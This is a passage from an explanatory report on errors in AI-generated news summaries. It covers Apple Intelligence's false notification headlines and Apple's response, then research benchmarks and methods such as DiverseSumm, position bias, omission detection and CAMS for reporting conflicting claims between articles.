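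The Nadal line looks like two stories merged into one, but the BBC's report does not describe a second alert that mentioned Nadal, which would be needed to establish this. The model could also have added a famous name on its own. The Washington Post summary is just as hard to trace. Futurism's *Poisoned Apple* notes that Hegseth was facing a confirmation hearing as nominee for defence secretary that week, and that the Associated Press story in the Post did not report that he had been fired. "Confirmed" may have come from alerts about hearings, but that is a guess without the original alerts.

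None of these cases shows that the model mixed up two notifications. In every case where the original is known well enough to classify the error, the error could have come from a single story.

The cases also don't show how often the summaries are wrong, because they are the ones journalists noticed and posted. In both the Mangione summary and the one about Littler's title, two of the three items were right. The BBC adds that most people's summaries are probably unique, since each depends on which alerts that phone has received. A newsroom therefore can't check what its readers see under its name, and it learns of an error only when someone sends in a screenshot.

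### The complaint, the suspension and the return

The BBC complained to Apple in December 2024, and Apple declined to comment. It first responded formally on 6 January 2025, according to the BBC's *Apple urged to withdraw 'out of control' AI news alerts*. Apple said that the features were still in beta testing, that the summaries were optional, and that an update would make it clearer when the text came from Apple Intelligence. At the time, the only mark on a summary was a small icon of an arrow and two lines of text, heise online's *Confusing AI summaries* reports.

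Journalists' organizations wanted Apple to withdraw the feature. Vincent Berthier of Reporters Without Borders objected that a clearer label "just transfers the responsibility to users", who would have to check whether each summary was true.

Less than two weeks later, Apple gave way and switched off summaries for news and entertainment apps in the test version of iOS 18.3, the iPhone's operating system, according to the BBC's *Apple suspends error-strewn AI generated news alerts*. MacRumors' *iOS 18.3 Temporarily Removes Notification Summaries for News* (2025) reports that summaries for other apps now appeared in italics and that the Settings app warned of possible errors. Users could also turn off an app's summaries from the lock screen, Silicon Republic reported.

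The suspension was the only one of these remedies certain to stop false headlines. Berthier wanted it to last until there was "zero risk" of another. News summaries returned to test versions after about six months, in July 2025, according to MacRumors' *iOS 26 Beta 4 Reintroduces Notification Summaries for News Apps* (2025), and reached the public with iOS 26 that autumn.

When Apple restored news summaries, it gave them more warnings than any other kind. Users now turn summaries on or off by category, and only the news option carries a red notice, quoted by AppleInsider: "Summarization may change the meaning of the original headlines. Verify information." Each news summary has a permanent line reading "Summarized by Apple Intelligence", according to 9to5Mac's *Here’s what Apple Intelligence summarized news notifications look like on iOS 26*, and the first one comes with buttons to continue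 or turn the feature off.

Apple also said it had improved the summaries themselves, which is harder to assess. A month after the public release, 9to5Mac remarked that Apple had not said much about what had changed.

iPhone Life's *How to Turn Off Summaries on iPhone* gives instructions for iOS 26.2, so the feature was still present in that version. In June 2026 Apple introduced a new 3-billion-parameter model for its devices and a 20-billion-parameter one for its most capable hardware, which uses 1 to 4 billion of those parameters at a time. *Apple Intelligence has 20+ brand new features in iOS 27* (Christoffel, 2026) reports that iOS 27 was released that September with a rebuilt Siri, Apple's voice assistant. On general text prompts covering many kinds of task, graders preferred the new smaller model's answers to its predecessor's 45.6% of the time and the predecessor's 23.3% of the time.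 This is a reason to expect fewer false headlines in notification summaries, but the only individual features for which Apple gave results were synthetic voices and dictation.

### An independent test of the model

AI Forensics, a nonprofit that investigates AI systems, published the best outside measurements in *On-Device Foundational Biases* (February 2026). It tested the model behind iOS 26's summaries through the framework that Apple gives to app developers. The research was about social bias, but much of it measures the errors in the table above, including which details a summary drops and whom it links the rest to.

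The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence pushes hallucinated stereotypes to millions of devices unprompted* describes the first experiment, which tested omission. The researchers wrote 200 fictitious news stories that mentioned the main person's ethnicity, made four versions of each that differed only in that ethnicity, and had the model summarize every version ten times, for 8,000 summaries. The model kept the ethnicity in 53% of summaries when the person was white, 64% when Black, 86% when Hispanic and 89% when Asian. Something other than the length of the text therefore affected what the model left out.

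Two further experiments used texts in which it was unclear which of two people a detail applied to. In more than 70,000 scenarios with two professions and an ambiguous pronoun, the model tied the pronoun to one profession 77% of the time, and 67% of those choices followed gender stereotypes. In 900 scenarios about other social traits, it invented an association 15% of the time, and 72% of those associations were stereotypical. In one text, one of two clients had tested positive, but it was unclear which, and the summary attributed the result to the gay client.

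This is close to what happened to Pelicot and Starmer, but the headlines about them were clear about who had done what, while these texts were deliberately ambiguous, as AppleInsider points out. The 15% therefore doesn't measure how often summaries of ordinary notifications go wrong. The developer framework may also differ from the notification feature in its adapter and instructions.

AI Forensics ran the same social scenarios on Google's Gemma3-1B, a model a third of the size, which invented associations in 6% of cases. Apple's error rate is therefore not simply the price of fitting a model on a phone. (A summary that leaves both people out would also avoid the error, so it would help to know how much Gemma had omitted.)

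### The originals were one tap away

Every false summary in the table had the correct text directly underneath, and an iPhone user only has to tap the stack to read it. A DroidRetriever user has to follow a link to a saved screenshot.

But readers saw the false line first, with the publisher's name and logo, so someone who trusts the BBC would have little reason to check the alert against the BBC's own reporting.

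Whether a reader taps probably also depends on the error. "Netanyahu arrested" is so startling that many people would open it and find the warrant. "Luke Littler won PDC World Championship" gives a darts fan the result, so there's less reason to look further. The line about the prison officer is true but omits the new development, her jail sentence, so it reads like a story from last week. If this is right, keeping the originals corrects dramatic errors better than plausible ones, and helps least with omissions. Testing this would require figures on how often people tap.

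Apple defends the summaries as a tool for triage. Its guide for Mac users describes them as a way to scan notifications for key details, and gives a busy group chat as an example. On this view, a summary only has to help people decide what to open, so a wrong word leads to one unnecessary tap at most. The summaries are also optional, and Apple labels them.

This is a good defence for the group chat. Forty messages about dinner are tedious to read, and the participants will probably open the chat anyway and notice any wrong detail. The defence is weaker for news, where an alert may be all someone reads of a story. Triage can also fail, since a reader who mistakes the prison officer's story for an old one will skip it.

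The label identifies Apple as the writer, which is fairer to the publisher, but it doesn't show which of three items is wrong. In the red notice, Apple asks users to verify the summary, which for a stack means opening it. In iDownloadBlog's guide, the writer reports always opening the stack and having found the summaries helpful two or three times at most.

Mantia (2025), in *AI Summaries*, questions whether a rewritten line is needed at all. Headlines are already short versions of articles, so if there is room for only three lines, the phone could show the beginnings of three headlines. The Telegraph's headline, cut after eight words, would read "Blow to Starmer as supermarket giant backs farmers", which is still true. The Phillips headline would lose its condition about the victims, as Apple's summary did. But a cut headline ends in dots, so the reader can see that something is missing,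 and the remaining words are the publisher's own.

Google sets different limits on its notification summaries for Pixel phones. They cover messaging apps, and Google's *Use AI to manage your notifications* explains that the phone may not generate a summary when the notifications are short. A rule like that would leave most news headlines as their editors wrote them. Users can see the full thread by expanding or tapping the notification.

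## Ten news articles on one event: which details are left out

Apple's model had about 20 words for three headlines, so it had to leave out almost everything. A model summarizing ten full news articles about one event has much more room. Ten newsrooms will mostly agree on what happened, but they interview different people, give different background and disagree about what comes next. A reader who wants only the agreed facts could read any one article, so the details that differ are the main reason to summarize all ten.

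Huang and colleagues built a test called DiverseSumm to measure how many of those details reach the summary.

### How the test finds the differences

Marking such a summary requires a list of the points on which the articles differ. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5, a cheap OpenAI model of the time, for most of the reading, and people checked the result. They started with 400 stories from Google News, each with about 40 articles, mostly from March 2023.

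The program looks for questions that are central to the event and that the articles answer differently. A question counts as central if at least 30% of the articles answer it. "Who won the election?" fails because every article gives the same answer, while "Will there be a recession?" could pass.

In a trial on ten stories, GPT-3.5 wrote 200 questions after reading one article per story, and only 10 met both conditions for a good question. When it read several articles per story, 19 questions met them.

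GPT-3.5 then extracted each article's answers, and a smaller model grouped the answers that meant the same thing. Huang and colleagues kept up to ten articles per story, choosing those that answered the most questions. Human annotators checked that every remaining answer addressed its question and appeared in at least one article. The test has 245 stories of ten articles each, with an average of 2.49 questions per story and 3.41 groups of answers per question. A typical summary therefore has to cover about eight points.

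One story is about American drug companies cutting the price of insulin. The question about it is what insulin prices mean for the healthcare system as a whole. According to the articles, a legal cap on prices would save lives, high prices hurt patients on fixed incomes, and nothing guarantees that companies will keep putting people before profits.

The list is also incomplete. In a small check, GPT-3.5 found only 64.6% of the answers that the articles contained. The 30% rule also excludes any topic that only one newspaper raised, so leaving out a scoop doesn't lower a summary's score.

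Sixteen annotators judged coverage for each answer and faithfulness for each sentence, counting a sentence as faithful if at least one article supported it. DiverseSumm measures omissions but not blurred viewpoints, because neither check tests whether the summary attributes claims to their sources. A summary that states one columnist's prediction as plain fact can pass both.

### What GPT-4 found and missed

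| Model | What it read | Faithful sentences | Points covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Five sentences from each article | 95.6% | 36.6% |
| GPT-3.5 (long-input version) | Full articles | 98.4% | 35.7% |
| LongChat-7B | Full articles | 92.5% | 30.0% |
| Vicuna-7B | Five sentences from each article | 78.4% | 13.4% |

GPT-4's coverage of under 40% is the best-known result from DiverseSumm. It describes a 2023 model and is now mostly of historical interest.

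The set-up may also partly explain this result. This version of GPT-4 accepted only 8,000 tokens, too few for ten articles, so it first extracted the most important sentences from each article and then summarized those. Ten articles contain about 7,600 words, and the fifty extracted sentences are perhaps a sixth of that, so GPT-4 may have lost many of the missing details before it began the summary. However, GPT-3.5 received every article in full and covered about as much, so having all the text did not prevent omissions, at least for a weaker model.

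The models did best on questions that began with "why" or "where" and worst on those that began with "how" or "what". Huang and colleagues suggest that articles tend to state reasons and places directly, whereas a question about implications requires the model to connect events. Their examples fit this explanation. One question was why some people welcomed "pumping the brakes" on AI development, and GPT-3.5's summary included both answers (misuse by bad actors and the need for regulation). The summary of the insulin story gave the size of the price cuts, the cap for Medicare patients and the critics' worry about people without insurance, but little about the wider healthcare system.

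For the insulin summary, the model was instructed to cover only diverse and conflicting information and to leave out whatever all the articles agreed on. The size of the price cuts was probably in most of the articles, so there was little reason to include it under those instructions, even though the cuts were the news.

### Shared facts and short summaries

The insulin summary fits a general pattern in which the models were more likely to include an answer when more articles contained it. This is the effect of agreement described earlier, and here it makes the models worse at the task.

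Models that read the full articles were better at covering common answers, while those that worked from extracted sentences, such as GPT-4, were better at covering rare ones. This may be because the extraction took the same number of sentences from every article, so an article with an unusual angle got as much space as each of the other nine.

Huang and colleagues got longer summaries from GPT-4 by telling it not to worry about the summary being too long. They considered this instruction the key to fuller summaries, but they used length as a stand-in for coverage when comparing prompts, so their comparison doesn't show whether the longer summaries covered more.

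Padmakumar, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence in *Principled Content Selection to Generate Diverse and Personalized Multi-Document Summaries*. They ran four models on DiverseSumm and measured coverage as the share of questions that GPT-4o could answer correctly from the summary. Their percentages aren't strictly comparable with those above, which count each answer separately. The last column below divides coverage by length.

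| Model | Average length | Coverage | Coverage per 100 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 298 words | 24% | 8.1 points |
| GPT-3.5 | 418 words | 33% | 7.9 points |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 602 words | 48% | 7.9 points |
| GPT-4o | 914 words | 55% | 6.0 points |

The models rank in the same order by summary length as by coverage, and the first three cover almost the same amount per word. Much of the apparent difference in skill between them could be a difference in how much they write. Four models are too few to prove this, and they also differ in other ways. Still, it makes sense to check the length of the summaries before comparing models on coverage.

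### Where an article stands in the input

The model receives the ten articles as one long text, usually in an arbitrary order. Position bias, the tendency to use material more or less depending on where it appears in that text, can determine whose views a summary includes. *Input Order Shapes LLM Semantic Alignment in Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) describes an experiment by Olabisi and Agrawal on tweets in different dialects, in which summaries could favour whichever group came first.

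On DiverseSumm, Huang and colleagues scored each summary against each of the ten articles separately. Summaries by the more faithful models matched the first and last articles best and the middle ones least, in a U-shaped curve. The less faithful models showed no clear pattern.

Wan, Vig and colleagues (2025), in *On Positional Bias of Faithfulness for Long-form Summarization*, point out that this score mixes up a summary's accuracy with how much of it comes from each article. Suppose a summary of five articles has five sentences, and each accurately reports a different article. Each article supports only one of the five sentences, so the summary appears to be 20% faithful to each, although it contains no errors. Wan and colleagues therefore matched each sentence to the article that best supported it, then checked whether the sentence was accurate.

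With this correction, they still found a U-shape in four of their six datasets, but the pattern in DiverseSumm was closer to a straight line. They attribute this partly to the task, which explicitly asks the model to bring the articles together.

They also moved the most important documents to the start, middle or end of the input and had GPT-4o summarize each version. For scientific papers, the "documents" were sections of one paper. The scores are for faithfulness, in percent.

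| Dataset | Important documents first | In the middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArXiv, scientific papers | 91.5 | 92.2 | 91.7 |
| PubMed, medical papers | 92.6 | 93.4 | 92.2 |
| MultiNews, news articles | 90.0 | 89.0 | 90.6 |
| MultiXScience, short scientific texts | 67.6 | 62.1 | 68.2 |
| SummHay, 100 documents per summary | 62.7 | 66.5 | 84.6 |

These results are more mixed than a simple U-shape, since the middle was the worst place in two datasets and the best in two others, though the differences for scientific papers are small. In SummHay, where the input runs to about 88,000 words, the end was better than the start by 22 points. Another experiment suggests that length changes the pattern. When Wan and colleagues added sections of a scientific paper one at a time, faithfulness first fell and then rose, apparently because the models began to focus on the end.

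The simplest remedy, telling the model which documents to focus on, partly worked. GPT-4o became more faithful to the first or last documents when prompted to focus on them, but it followed instructions about the middle less reliably. On DiverseSumm, a prompt to focus on the middle articles made it more faithful to them, but a prompt to focus on the last articles improved faithfulness to the middle ones even more.

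Three methods that were more elaborate than the ordinary prompt did worse on every dataset. Hierarchical merging summarizes each document separately and then combines the summaries. Incremental updating summarizes the first document and revises the summary after reading each of the others. Calibration summarizes the documents in different orders and combines the results. Incremental updating did worse because the model tended either to keep its summary of the first document or to replace it with a summary of the last. The other two methods make the model summarize its own summaries, which creates another opportunity for errors.

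All of this concerns faithfulness. A summary with one accurate sentence about the fifth article counts as fully faithful to it, even if it leaves out everything else the article reported. Padmakumar and colleagues' measurement of coverage by article position on DiverseSumm is more relevant to omissions. GPT-4o covered the early articles best, Llama 3.1 covered the late ones best, and GPT-3.5 and Claude covered the middle ones slightly less well, so no single ordering would suit all four models.

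Newer models may have less of this problem. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) found that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, showed little position bias when answering questions from several documents. It concludes that more reasoning generally reduces the bias. The result may not fully apply to summaries, because a question may depend on one passage, while a summary has to draw on all ten articles.

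### Choosing a varied set of points before writing

A model that reads ten articles and summarizes them in one go has to choose the content and the wording together. Padmakumar and colleagues split the work into three steps. A language model first breaks each article into key points, each with one piece of information. A mathematical rule then picks a varied subset, and the language model rewrites the chosen points as a summary.

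The rule is a determinantal point process, a way of drawing a random subset in which similar items rarely appear together. It starts from a matrix L, a table of the similarity between every pair of points, in which each point has a similarity of 1 to itself. *Graphical structure of conditional independencies in determinantal point processes* (2014) gives the probability of drawing exactly the set A as

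P(A) = det(L_A) / det(L + I)

Here L_A is the part of the table that covers only the points in A, det is the determinant, and I is the identity matrix, which has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The denominator is the same for every set, so the probability is proportional to the determinant of the chosen points' similarity matrix.

For two points with similarity s, the determinant is 1 × 1 − s × s, or 1 − s². Suppose the list for the insulin story contains these three points:

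- Eli Lilly is cutting its insulin prices by 70%.
- Lilly's insulin will cost 70% less.
- Patients without insurance may still struggle to pay.

If the two statements about Lilly have a similarity of 0.9, their determinant is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19. If the first and third statements have a similarity of 0.1, their determinant is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The process is therefore about five times as likely to draw the varied pair as the repetitive one. Two identical statements have a determinant of zero, so the process never draws both.

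Maximal marginal relevance, the older rule described earlier, adds one passage at a time until it reaches a fixed number. A determinantal process assigns a probability to every possible set, whatever its size, so the number of points can vary with how much the articles differ.

The formula also means that a unique detail can be left out by chance. If a point resembles nothing else in the list, every set without it has a matching set with it that has the same determinant, so the process draws the point only half the time. If nine articles state a point in identical words, the process draws one of the nine copies with a probability of 9/10. Sampling in this way, as Padmakumar and colleagues did, therefore removes repetition but still favours what most articles share.

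The table gives the results on DiverseSumm, as the percentage of questions that GPT-4o could answer from the summary.

| Model writing the summary | Articles in one prompt | All key points, no selection | Key points chosen by GPT-4o | Determinantal process |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 33.2 | 34.7 | 43.7 | 47.1 |
| GPT-4o | 55.2 | 54.4 | 57.5 | 58.1 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 47.8 | 56.8 | 53.7 | 59.2 |
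| Llama 3.1 70B | 24.3 | 34.6 | 33.8 | 36.5 |

The full method raised coverage by 11 to 14 points for three of the models, but by only 3 for GPT-4o, which started highest. Most stories have few questions, so Padmakumar and colleagues also generated a set with 100 questions per story. On that set the gains were 7 to 12 points, including 7 for GPT-4o.

Most of the gain came from having GPT-4o choose the key points, which helped every model. The determinantal process added another 0.6 to 5.5 points. On the larger set of questions, it added 1 to 3 points for three models and nothing for GPT-3.5. A developer could get much of the benefit without that process by selecting key points in a separate step before writing the summary.

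The summaries by GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 and Llama stayed about the same length, so they covered more in the same space. Claude's grew from 602 to 890 words, which may account for much of its improvement.

The results also depend on how the method measures similarity. A narrower setting, which treats only very close points as similar, raised GPT-4o's coverage from 58.1% to 61.5% and Claude's from 59.2% to 63.5%. A wider setting reduced Claude's coverage to 52.0%, lower than when it used the points that GPT-4o chose. These differences are as large as the differences between selection methods.

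The process improved coverage of articles at every position, including those the models already used most. The models had been leaving out details from those articles too, so position bias can't be the only cause of the omissions.

If a user has a particular interest, the same rule can account for it by multiplying each similarity by both points' relevance scores. For two points with relevance r₁ and r₂ and similarity s, the determinant becomes r₁²r₂²(1 − s²). When Padmakumar and colleagues tested this with invented user interests, GPT-4o's summaries contained answers to 69.7% of the relevant questions, compared with 64.1% when it wrote from a single prompt.

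Neither version checks whether a point is true. If one newspaper gets a fact wrong, the error may be unlike anything in the other nine articles, and the process favors it for being different. Padmakumar and colleagues acknowledge that a system for real users would need some measure of reliability. Like maximal marginal relevance, the process also tends to treat conflicting figures as repetition.

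### Newer models against human writers

All the models discussed so far are old. In *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) tested five that were current in spring 2026: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5. They compared the models' summaries with human ones on five datasets: Chinese novels, scientific papers rewritten for the public, recorded conference talks, European Union laws, and the news stories in DiverseSumm.

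Raters saw one human summary and five model summaries in random order, without knowing which was which. They scored each from 1 to 5 on four qualities and then ranked all six. Across the datasets, they ranked the human summary above each model's in 66% to 90% of comparisons.

The human summaries for some datasets were already public, so the models might have seen them in training. Liu and colleagues therefore had people write new summaries for 24 items per dataset. The writers followed the same instructions as the models, had up to two hours per item, and couldn't use AI. The table shows how far the human scores on DiverseSumm were above or below the five models' average.

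| Quality | Original references | Newly written summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Informativeness | +0.38 | +0.44 |
| Faithfulness | +0.32 | +0.38 |
| Coherence | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Conciseness | +0.07 | +0.08 |

The column for the new summaries is safer to rely on, because it is unclear what the "original references" were. Huang and colleagues used a set of questions and answers as the reference for each story, and Wan and colleagues left DiverseSumm out of their reordering experiment because it had no reference summaries.

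Informativeness is the score closest to coverage. A 3 means the summary has the most important points but lacks several secondary details, and a 5 means it omits nothing that would change the reader's understanding. Human writers lead by 0.44 on this scale, a clear but modest gap. The gap can't be converted into a share of omitted points, so it can't be used to compare the 2026 models with GPT-4's 37%.

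The instructions can't explain the gap, because they called for details that only some articles contained, different interpretations of the event, and both versions of any important conflict. Lack of space is also an unlikely cause. People conveyed more of what mattered even though, in all five datasets, their summaries were shorter relative to the sources than the models' summaries were. The models also followed the order of the source more closely than people did, who reorganized the material.

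The gap seems to widen as sources get longer, although the evidence comes from scientific papers rather than news articles. Humans led in informativeness by 0.18 on the shortest third of the papers and by 0.54 on the longest third.

Two changes to the prompts helped a little. Human summaries won 71% of comparisons on informativeness with the ordinary prompt, averaged over the models and datasets. This share fell to 66% when the models first listed the three to five most important claims and the evidence for each, and to 69% when they checked a draft for omissions and errors and then revised it. Tu and colleagues' small model also benefited from criticising its own first answer, so the approach seems worth using, though it is far from solving the problem.

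The human summaries were more accurate too. Liu and colleagues used four automatic methods to check the claims in the DiverseSumm summaries against the articles. On average, the human summaries scored 0.816 and the models' summaries between 0.737 and 0.763. That careful human writers scored only 0.816 suggests the checkers also rejected some accurate claims, so the difference between humans and models is more informative than the scores themselves.

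Newer models have since appeared, and the gap may be smaller now.

### Why omissions are hard to detect

Huang and colleagues could count omissions because they had a list of points that a summary should include, which took a long pipeline and sixteen annotators to make. Ordinary readers have no such list, and checking each sentence of a summary against the articles won't show them what it left out.

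Language models also struggle to notice what is missing, even when the task is simple. *AbsenceBench* (2025) gave models a document and an edited copy with parts removed, and asked what was missing. They did poorly, and did worse when fewer parts were missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models spotted added text with F1 scores of 86.2% to 99.5%, but that these scores fell by an average of 56.9% for removed text. The suggested explanation is that models attend to the words in their input, and a gap contains none. Marking the gaps with placeholders improved the results substantially.

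Omissions are harder still to detect in a summary, since it rewords the source and is supposed to leave most of it out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* describes a medical example in which an LLM judge approved a clinical note and two altered versions that were missing an important examination finding. A procedure that checked the facts one at a time identified the missing finding in one of the altered notes.

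To check facts one at a time, someone must decide which facts matter. In *OmitEHR*, Lin (2026) trained a detector on summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were in wide use. The detector learned which sentences in a patient's record clinicians tend to include, and it flags such sentences when an AI summary omits them. It predicted the clinicians' choices better than a prompted LLM judge did and took less than 20 seconds per summary. News has no obvious equivalent, because what matters in ten articles about insulin depends on whether the reader is a patient or an investor.

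In *COVERAGE-TRACE*, Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026) leave that choice to the user and test whether a summary contains one particular fact. They change the source and observe how a language model responds to the unchanged summary.

In one example, a speaker in a meeting says that nearly three quarters of primary schools are doing well. One summary repeats the figure, while another says only "a large share". The method replaces "three quarters" in the transcript with "two thirds". The summary that repeats the original figure now conflicts with its source, so a language model should assign it a lower probability. The vaguer summary fits both versions, so its probability should change less.

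The calculation starts with the average log-probability that the model assigns to the words of the summary S, given the source X:

ℓ(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(sₜ | X, s₁ … sₜ₋₁)

T is the number of tokens in the summary, and sₜ is the token at position t. The model writes nothing, and only scores the existing text. The method repeats this with the altered source X′ and takes the difference:

Δ = ℓ(S | X) − ℓ(S | X′)

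A large Δ suggests that the summary contains the fact, and a small one suggests an omission. The result can depend on the chosen replacement, so the fuller version averages Δ over up to three, such as "two thirds", "one half" and "one third".

Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts. The summaries in each pair were almost the same, but one lacked a reason, qualification, number or other fact. They measured performance with AUROC, the chance that the method rates a randomly chosen incomplete summary as more likely to have an omission than a randomly chosen complete one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

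Four small open models scored between 0.713 and 0.779 with one replacement per fact. Averaging over several replacements raised the scores to between 0.764 and 0.825. The best method that only compared texts scored 0.640. When the researchers mismatched the facts and the replacements, the scores fell almost to chance, which is good evidence that the method responds to the right part of the source.

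But it also responds to wording. Replacing "simple" in a transcript with "straightforward" hardly changes the meaning, but it can still make a summary that says "simple" less probable. Karkehabadi and colleagues measured the effect of such paraphrases and subtracted it from the effect of changing the fact. This lowered the single-replacement scores from 0.713–0.779 to 0.591–0.624. (The adjusted scores use 76 of the pairs, because four had no usable paraphrase.) A good part of the original signal therefore came from matching words rather than meaning. This is a serious weakness for summaries, which constantly reword their sources.

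The test set is also small, with 80 pairs, and an automatic check found construction errors in 12 of them. Excluding those 12 changed the results little. The method scored highest on numbers (0.888) and lowest on the reasons for decisions (0.719).

Applying it to ten news articles would also be difficult when they repeat a detail. If all ten report that Lilly is cutting its prices by 70%, changing the figure in one leaves nine correct copies, and the summary's probability may hardly change. The user would have to find and change every copy. A detail that appears in only one article needs only one change, and models leave out these details most often.

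## News reports that contradict each other

News articles about one event can also give incompatible answers to the same question. Guan uses the example of a drug recall. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put the recall in Class I, its most serious category, because of an impurity in the medicine. In one article, the company says the impurity came from a solvent supplier. In another, FDA investigators trace it to the company's own plant in Ohio. A third article advises patients not to stop taking the medicine without talking to a doctor.

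An ordinary language model's summary of these articles included the Class I recall, the advice to patients, and "an impurity linked to a third-party solvent supplier", but left out the plant in Ohio. Someone who read only the summary would think the cause was known and the company was not to blame.

This is silent resolution, which means reporting one side of a conflict without mentioning the other. The model also dropped the words "the company said", so it stated as fact a claim by the party with the most to lose.

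### Why the usual scores miss it

If the summary had given both explanations but left out the advice to patients, someone might have stopped taking the medicine. That would be a serious omission, but the rest of the summary would be as reliable as before. Leaving out the plant is different because it changes how the reader should interpret the sentence about the supplier.

Coverage doesn't reflect this difference. If the required points are the recall class, the supplier, the plant and the advice, both summaries score 3/4.

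Checking faithfulness doesn't help either, because many programs require only one source to support each claim, as DiverseSumm does. One article blames the supplier, so all three claims in the ordinary summary would pass.

Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, propose checking each claim against each document separately. A claim has a conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. Their first measure is the share of claims with a conflict. The second takes, for each claim,

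contradicting documents ÷ (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

and averages the result over all claims. Lower is better for both. In the recall summary, one of the three claims has a conflict, so the first measure is 1/3. One document supports that claim and one contradicts it, so the second measure is (0 + 1/2 + 0)/3, or about 0.17.

The method finds conflicts well, correctly judging whether a claim had one in 93% of 2,293 test items. But it can give a worse score to the summary a reader would want. For example, a summary might say, "The company blames a supplier, but investigators traced the contamination to its plant." If the program treats this as one claim, both articles support part of it and there is no conflict. If the program splits it in two, each half matches only one article, and two of the summary's four claims may now have a conflict. The honest summary would then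 score 1/2, worse than the 1/3 for the misleading one. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on how the program splits claims.

### How CAMS finds a conflict before writing

Guan's remedy is CAMS (Claim-Anchored Multi-document Summarization), the system mentioned earlier that groups equivalent claims. It compares what the articles claim before it writes anything, in seven steps:

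1. A language model, Claude Opus 4.8, breaks each article into atomic claims, about 21 per article. With each claim, it copies out the words in the article that support it. Claims have to make sense alone, so "he said troops would be sent" becomes a sentence with the minister's name and the day.
2. An ordinary program searches the article for the copied words and records their position. (Models often miscount when asked for positions.) It finds 88% of quotes exactly and another 9% after allowing for small differences, such as punctuation. It drops claims whose quotes it can't find.
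3. The system groups equivalent claims from different articles. Three articles report the Class I recall, so this becomes one claim with three quotes behind it.
4. A smaller model looks for contradictions between the groups. It gave a probability of 0.91 that the claims about the supplier and the plant contradict each other, well above the threshold of 0.7.
5. The system selects claims for the summary. Besides weighing agreement between articles against repetition, as described earlier, it favours claims that their own quotes support. For claims that conflict, a separate policy determines whether to report both sides.
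6. Claude writes the summary from the selected claims alone. Each claim has a label, and each sentence must end with the labels of the claims it uses. The system turns these labels into links to the original quotes.
7. Another model checks that the quotes support each sentence as a whole, and then each fact within it. If a sentence fails, the system tries up to two repairs and then deletes it.

In the fourth step, the system compares two claims only if they are similar but ended up in different groups, or if they mention the same name or number. This limits the number of comparisons, since ten articles with 21 claims each would produce 21,945 pairs.

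The writing model doesn't have to detect the dispute over the recall, because the system has already recorded it. It also doesn't have to determine which account is right. Both could be true if contaminated solvent from the supplier entered the medicine at the Ohio plant, but readers can consider this possibility only if they see both explanations.

Each step can introduce errors. In a sample of 300 claims, the model added wrong context to 12%, for example by filling in the wrong person or time. Keeping the original quote beside each claim reduces the harm from these errors, because the two can be compared later.

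### Why "30 killed" and "47 killed" look alike

To group claims, CAMS first converts each one into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measures how close the embeddings are. This works well for different wordings of the same fact but badly for numbers within claims.

Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, tested 13 embedding models with questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?" Each question had two possible answers that differed only in the number, such as a 20% stake and a 5% stake. On average, the models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. This may be because many models respond more to how numbers are written than to how close they are in value. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found this pattern in 19 of 24 models.

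A system that merges claims by similarity could combine "30 killed" with "47 killed", state one figure, and cite both articles for it. This would be worse than choosing one figure without mentioning the conflict, because one of the cited articles would give the other number.

Requiring each claim to imply the other prevents most such merges. If 47 people died, then at least 30 did, so a test in that direction alone might accept the merge. But 30 deaths don't imply 47, so the test in the other direction should reject it.

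Guan measured the effect of the test for mutual implication on 100 news topics for which people had already matched statements to their sources. When the system used similarity alone, 71% of the pairs it grouped together were correct, compared with 90% when it used the test. The system still merged different claims in 3% of cases and split equivalent claims in 21%. A split can cause repetition because the writer may receive the same fact under two labels.

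### How many conflicts reach the summary

Guan tested CAMS on all 245 stories in DiverseSumm, a dataset for which Huang and colleagues had collected ten articles per story. Two annotators marked the conflicts in every story, then resolved their differences by discussion. Before the discussion, their agreement was 0.65, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it isn't always obvious what counts as a conflict.

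CAMS had two main competitors. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the summary in a single call and cited passages. The method in *Attribute First, then Generate* (2024) selects short spans of source text before writing, then cites them.

Guan says a system "surfaces" a conflict when it reports the disagreement instead of silently choosing one side. A separate score measures whether the system credits each side to the right articles.

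| System | Divergent facts covered | Conflicts surfaced | Sides correctly attributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 41% | 18% | not reported |
| *Attribute First, then Generate* | 47% | 22% | 55% |
| CAMS | 58% | 61% | 73% |

The ordinary model typically gave a single value, as if the articles agreed. The span method reported only slightly more conflicts, even though its citations are precise. This suggests that CAMS does better because it compares claims with each other, and that more precise citations aren't enough.

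CAMS still leaves out 39% of the conflicts. If the 73% applies only to the conflicts it reports, it both reports and correctly attributes about 45% of all conflicts (0.61 × 0.73).

Some of the losses probably come from the contradiction model. In a separate sample of 100 news topics, it recognized 65% of contradictions, and only 81% of those it flagged were real. A summary based on a false alarm could describe a dispute between two newspapers that agree.

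### Telling the model to report both sides

CAMS needs 7 to 14 language model calls for each summary. Telling an ordinary model to report disagreements would be much simpler, and several studies have tried this.

*The Rashomon Wikipedia* (Creanga, Dinu and Dinu, 2026) scored a model's summaries from 0 to 1 on how well they preserved the conflict between claims in the Romanian and Turkish Wikipedia articles on Vlad the Impaler's night attack on an Ottoman camp in 1462. When simply asked to summarize, the model scored 0.60 and often chose one side's version of a disputed point, such as whether the attack had succeeded. When told to state what each source claims and leave the dispute unresolved, it scored 1.00.

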